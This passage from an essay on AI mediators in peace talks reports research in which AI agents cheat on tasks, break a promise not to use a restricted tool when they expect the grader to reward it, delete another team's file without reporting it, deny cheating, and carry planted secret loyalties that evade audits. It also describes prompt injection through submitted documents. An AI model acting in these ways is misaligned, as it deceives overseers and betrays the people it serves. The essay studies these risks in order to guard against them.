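Separate systems protect secrets best, because neither side has to trust the other's software. But each system is an adviser that favours its own client, and a rich government could probably afford a better one than its opponent. A party may also be at a disadvantage if it openly lets AI speak for it, as *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) found in an experiment with 2,234 people in the United States. Players in groups of three divided 12 points, and any two could agree on a split and leave out the third. The screen labelled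 each player as human or AI, though all were people.

In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less than players labelled as human. They were part of fewer final agreements (83.5 per cent, compared with 88.2 per cent), but most of the gap came from smaller shares in the agreements they joined. People facing one opponent of each kind offered the one labelled as AI less from the start. The gap was nearly as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, and ten rounds with the same partners did not clearly reduce it. The players were strangers bargaining over small sums, so peace talks may work differently. A human go-between could avoid much of the problem by presenting each position as the party's own, once the party's leaders had approved it.

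If a human mediator is responsible for the system's output, the parties and the public have someone to question, which none of the technical arrangements provides. This takes time, because the mediator has to read everything the system writes before it reaches a delegation. An envoy who approves hundreds of messages a day accepts responsibility for them without controlling what they say, so the mediator would have to limit the system to as much work as one team can check.

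For talks between enemies, the most defensible choice is probably an open-weight model run on a neutral host's own computers, under a human mediator whom both sides have accepted. It would be slower and perhaps less capable than the best commercial model, but no company or distant government could end the talks by withdrawing it. A commercial model would be adequate for public documents, because they contain no secrets. In either case, the mediator should keep enough records on paper to continue the next day without the software.

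## What the system must aim at and how the parties could check it

An AI mediator will tend to pursue whatever its developers rewarded in training, even if it runs on a neutral host's computers. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its developers intended it to pursue. It isn't obvious what developers should want a mediator to pursue, because getting an agreement signed, satisfying the delegates and securing a lasting peace can require different conduct.

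Imagine a government and an armed movement negotiating over a highland district. The movement's 3,000 fighters would disarm, and a new police force would take over. The mediator can propose one of three drafts. The vague draft promises "a balanced police force". The detailed draft recruits half the officers locally and has the fighters hand in their weapons in four stages as those officers start work. The one-sided draft disarms the fighters at once and lets the government choose every officer. The numbers below are invented:

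| Draft | Chance that both sides sign | Delegates' approval that day | Chance of five years without fighting, if signed | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 90% | 8 out of 10 | 30% | 27% |
| Detailed | 60% | 6 out of 10 | 70% | 42% |
| One-sided | 50% | 4 out of 10 | 90% | 45% |

A system trained to maximise signatures would propose the vague draft. It would also gain by telling the government that "balanced" means mostly government officers and telling the movement the opposite. Both sides would sign, and the fighting would probably resume when the first officers arrived.

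A system trained for immediate approval would choose the same draft, but the damage would start earlier. Suppose the government's delegate boasts in private that the army could retake the district in a month. Questioning the boast might lower the system's rating, so it would learn to agree, and the delegate would return to the table less willing to compromise.

A system that aimed at lasting peace would favour the one-sided draft here, by 45 to 42. A district may be quiet because its people are too weak to resist the police they fear. Developers would have to wait five years to score each agreement, so in practice they would train the system on another model's forecasts of durability. The system might then learn to produce agreements that get high forecasts, whether or not they last. Developers could add fairness to the score, but the two sides disagree about what is fair.

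The fourth possible aim is to follow a procedure that both sides have accepted. The procedure might require the mediator to ask both sides the same questions, get permission before passing anything on, and check that every clause names a date and a responsible person. The vague draft would fail that last check. A system with this aim could still ask every question and ignore the answers, or keep to its timetable even if a village was burning. The rules might also favour one side. For instance, equal speaking time would disadvantage a delegation that needs an interpreter, because interpreting would use up part of its time.

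Procedure is still the best of the four as a training target, because both sides can check the same day whether the system followed it, and it can include the commitment to honesty that makes a mediator's warnings believable. People should judge whether the procedure leads to fair and lasting agreements, and revise it between talks.

### Evidence that models pursue what developers score

Training for approval can make a model less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small LLMs on the preferences of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Qwen3-8B learned to write social media posts that beat the untrained model's about 57.5 per cent of the time, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. Both models put more disinformation into campaign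 messages after training. Telling the models to stay truthful did not prevent the increases.

A more direct test comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. When the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's behaviour doesn't show which motive it is following. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

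They did this with early and late versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the results:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
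|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would score well. A mediator with this trait might keep a delegation's secret only while it predicted that someone would grade its discretion. But these versions had not received safety training, the tests were mostly about coding, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The results are a reason to test a mediator for the trait, but they don't show that every released model has it.

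Released models cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested by early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

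These figures show that the choice of model matters, but they don't give the chance that a model will betray a delegation, because the tests didn't involve negotiation. Even a low rate of cheating can add up. If talks offered 200 separate opportunities to cheat like those in the tests, a model that cheated 0.8 per cent of the time would have about an 80 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which is a concern for anyone who wants to run an open-weight model on a neutral host.

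AI models may be more likely to cheat when a task is harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was harder to find. Honest solutions are also hard to find in peace talks. But simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut cheating by about 88 per cent without making the models less successful. In mediation, one such change would be to make the program that scores drafts reject any clause without a date.

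Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the five models tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit to cheating.

### Serving two sides that disagree

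Most AI systems serve one principal, the person or organisation they act for. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models that represented one principal in conversations with someone else. For example, an agent selling a car had to hide the lowest price the owner would accept from a pushy buyer. Nine models failed in less than 20 per cent of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from their own principal. With better instructions or further training, models leaked less information but refused more requests, or the reverse.

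A mediator's position is harder because both sides are its principals, and each is also the person from whom it must protect the other's secrets. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the general problem of serving several people as a choice among permitted actions. With two parties, the system would choose the action that maximises:

w₁ · U₁ + w₂ · U₂

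U₁ and U₂ are the parties' gains, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights the system gives them. Equal weights don't guarantee fairness, because a party can in effect double its own weight by reporting all its gains as twice as large. It is safer to rely mainly on rules about what the system may not do to either side, such as reveal a confidence or misstate an offer.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on conflicting instructions from users. The models were supposed to follow the person with more authority, such as a chief executive over an engineer, but a mediator can't apply that rule to enemies, who have no common superior. Even with a clear hierarchy, most models followed instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Privacy also weakened over time, with Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falling from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100 over ten rounds of requests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but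 only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. The users were simulated office workers, and delegates negotiating over a war would probably push harder.

According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for its models give priority to instructions from the company that runs the platform, then the developer who builds on it, then the users. Two delegations would both be users, so the host could override either of them, and secret instructions from the host could make the system work against both. The delegations would therefore need to read and approve the host's instructions before the talks.

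These instructions could form a charter that outranks any request from one side. Only the two sides together could change the charter. Either side could stop its own conversations with the system at any time, because mediation is voluntary. The human mediator could pause the system for everyone and correct a mistake, but would have to tell both delegations what had changed. The system should never resist a pause, even if it predicts that the talks will fail without its help.

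Suppose the movement's envoy in the highland talks has privately admitted to the system that a mixed police force would be acceptable. The envoy then asks the system to tell the government that the movement will never accept one, and to recommend a purely local force. The system should refuse both requests. It could instead help the envoy explain why government officers frighten people in the district, provided it would give the government the same help in explaining its own fears. Reporting the request to the government would discourage the envoy from confiding in the system again. The charter should say in advance that such requests stay confidential but go into a record that the human mediator can read.

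### How the parties could game the system

The simplest way to game a mediator is to exaggerate. Suppose nine representatives of the highland district score three versions of the police clause from 0 to 10, and a bloc of four overstates its preference for B:

| Representatives | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Two | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Bloc of four, honest | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Bloc of four, exaggerating | 1 | 10 | 0 |
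| Average if the bloc is honest | 7.7 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Average if the bloc exaggerates | 5.0 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

The exaggeration changes the winner from A to B. It would not affect a ranking rule, because the bloc ranks the versions B, A, C either way. Under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, A wins because it beats B 5 to 4 and C 7 to 2.

But the bloc can also game the ranking by putting A last, below C, which it likes even less. C then beats A by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and A still beats B by 5 to 4. These results form a circle, and A's win over B is the narrowest, so B wins. The trick is risky because if A's three strongest supporters respond by putting B last, C wins, although seven of the nine honestly like it least. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that with three or more possible winners, any rule that picks one without using chance can sometimes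 reward a false ranking, unless one person's ranking always decides the result.

A party could also flood a consultation with fake participants. Suppose 600 real people answer and 40 per cent support a clause. Adding 400 fake supporters would raise apparent support to 64 per cent. Giving each community equal weight, as the organisers of the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues did, confines the distortion to the community that the fakes claim to belong to. But under max-min agreement, a few fakes in a small community could block a statement. Trusted local organisations could give each real participant a code that works once. They would have to do this without keeping a list of names, because an army could seize the list and endanger the people on it.

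The parties might also try to steer the model through the text they submit. An LLM receives both its instructions and a delegation's documents as text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as a command. Gray Swan tests models for this weakness separately. Yang and colleagues also found that the interfaces they tested had no separate channel for each user, so they had to put everyone's messages into one block of text and label each with a name. A mediating system should keep the two sides' submissions apart and treat them only as evidence. A person should also compare any surprising summary with the original document.

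### What each check can establish

Each side could begin by writing its own tests and running them on the system without showing them to the developer or the other side. The government might test whether the system ever reveals troop numbers, and the movement might test whether it calls their fighters criminals. Such tests are good at finding the faults each side fears most, but a system can pass them and still have those faults. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. It might also behave differently if it recognised a test. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that reliably finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

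Researchers have tested systems for even-handedness by swapping the parties' names, which shows whether the names alone change how a system treats the sides. In the highland case, a system that recommended staged disarmament for the movement should recommend the same for the government if the two exchanged roles. But only one side has tanks and ministries, so a complete swap would require rewriting most of the facts. The model might also identify the real conflict from its geography. A system that passes the test could still give both sides equally bad advice.

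Published rules let each side compare what the system did with what it should have done. Wherever possible, the rules should produce results that anyone can recompute, such as a count of votes. A log can show what the system told each side and when, if neither the host nor the parties can alter it afterwards. It can't fully show why, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer. Some logs also can't be opened safely during the talks. If the mediator had described one side's admission of weakness only vaguely to the other, a log proving that it followed the plan would reveal the full admission.

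The parties also need proof that the model in the talks is the one they tested. A cryptographic hash turns a model's files into a short code, and changing even one number in the files gives a different code. Some chips can sign a statement giving the code for the files they have loaded, which each side can compare with its own. The code should cover the instructions and supporting software as well as the model. A match is strong evidence against a secret substitution, though both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. It does not show whether the original model was fair. For that, the parties would need what *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls integrity, meaning nobody can secretly edit the model, its training data or the systems used to train it.

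Specialists can also inspect a model's internals, the patterns of numbers it computes while producing an answer, which can reveal things that its words don't. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which this kind of monitoring found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. But the method is still immature, and few armed movements employ anyone who could use it or judge the result.

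### Why a hidden loyalty is hard to rule out

The parties' worst fear may be that someone has built the system to serve the other side. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. They report that one widely used model systematically consulted a specific person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A delegation that discovered such a habit in its mediator would probably leave, even though the habit does not prove a deliberate secret loyalty.

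Testing is a weak defence against a secret loyalty because the loyalty might affect the system's behaviour only in a rare situation, such as the drawing of a final border. If one conversation in 10,000 resembled that situation, 300 randomly chosen tests would have about a 3 per cent chance of including such a conversation. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside testers rarely detected a loyalty planted in small models, even when they knew whom it served, although checking the training data did reveal it.

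Inspecting a model's internals may not settle the matter either. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggests looking for signs that a model gives one actor a special role in guiding what it does, compared with similar actors. But every model knows more about some governments than others, and that knowledge may look much like loyalty.

The developer's training records are therefore probably the best evidence, but companies guard them closely and each side would want its own experts to examine them. Many developers who publish a model's parameters still keep its training data private.

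The parties could also limit the effect of a hidden loyalty by having each draft reviewed by two other models, one chosen by each side and built by developers in rival countries. A slanted clause would then have to get past both models and the human delegates. The reviewers should work separately, because AI agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's successful cheat went on to cheat, and that 34 per cent cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. Two models trained on much of the same text may also share a bias that neither would detect, so people from both sides still need to read line by line any clause that decides who polices a district or where a border runs.
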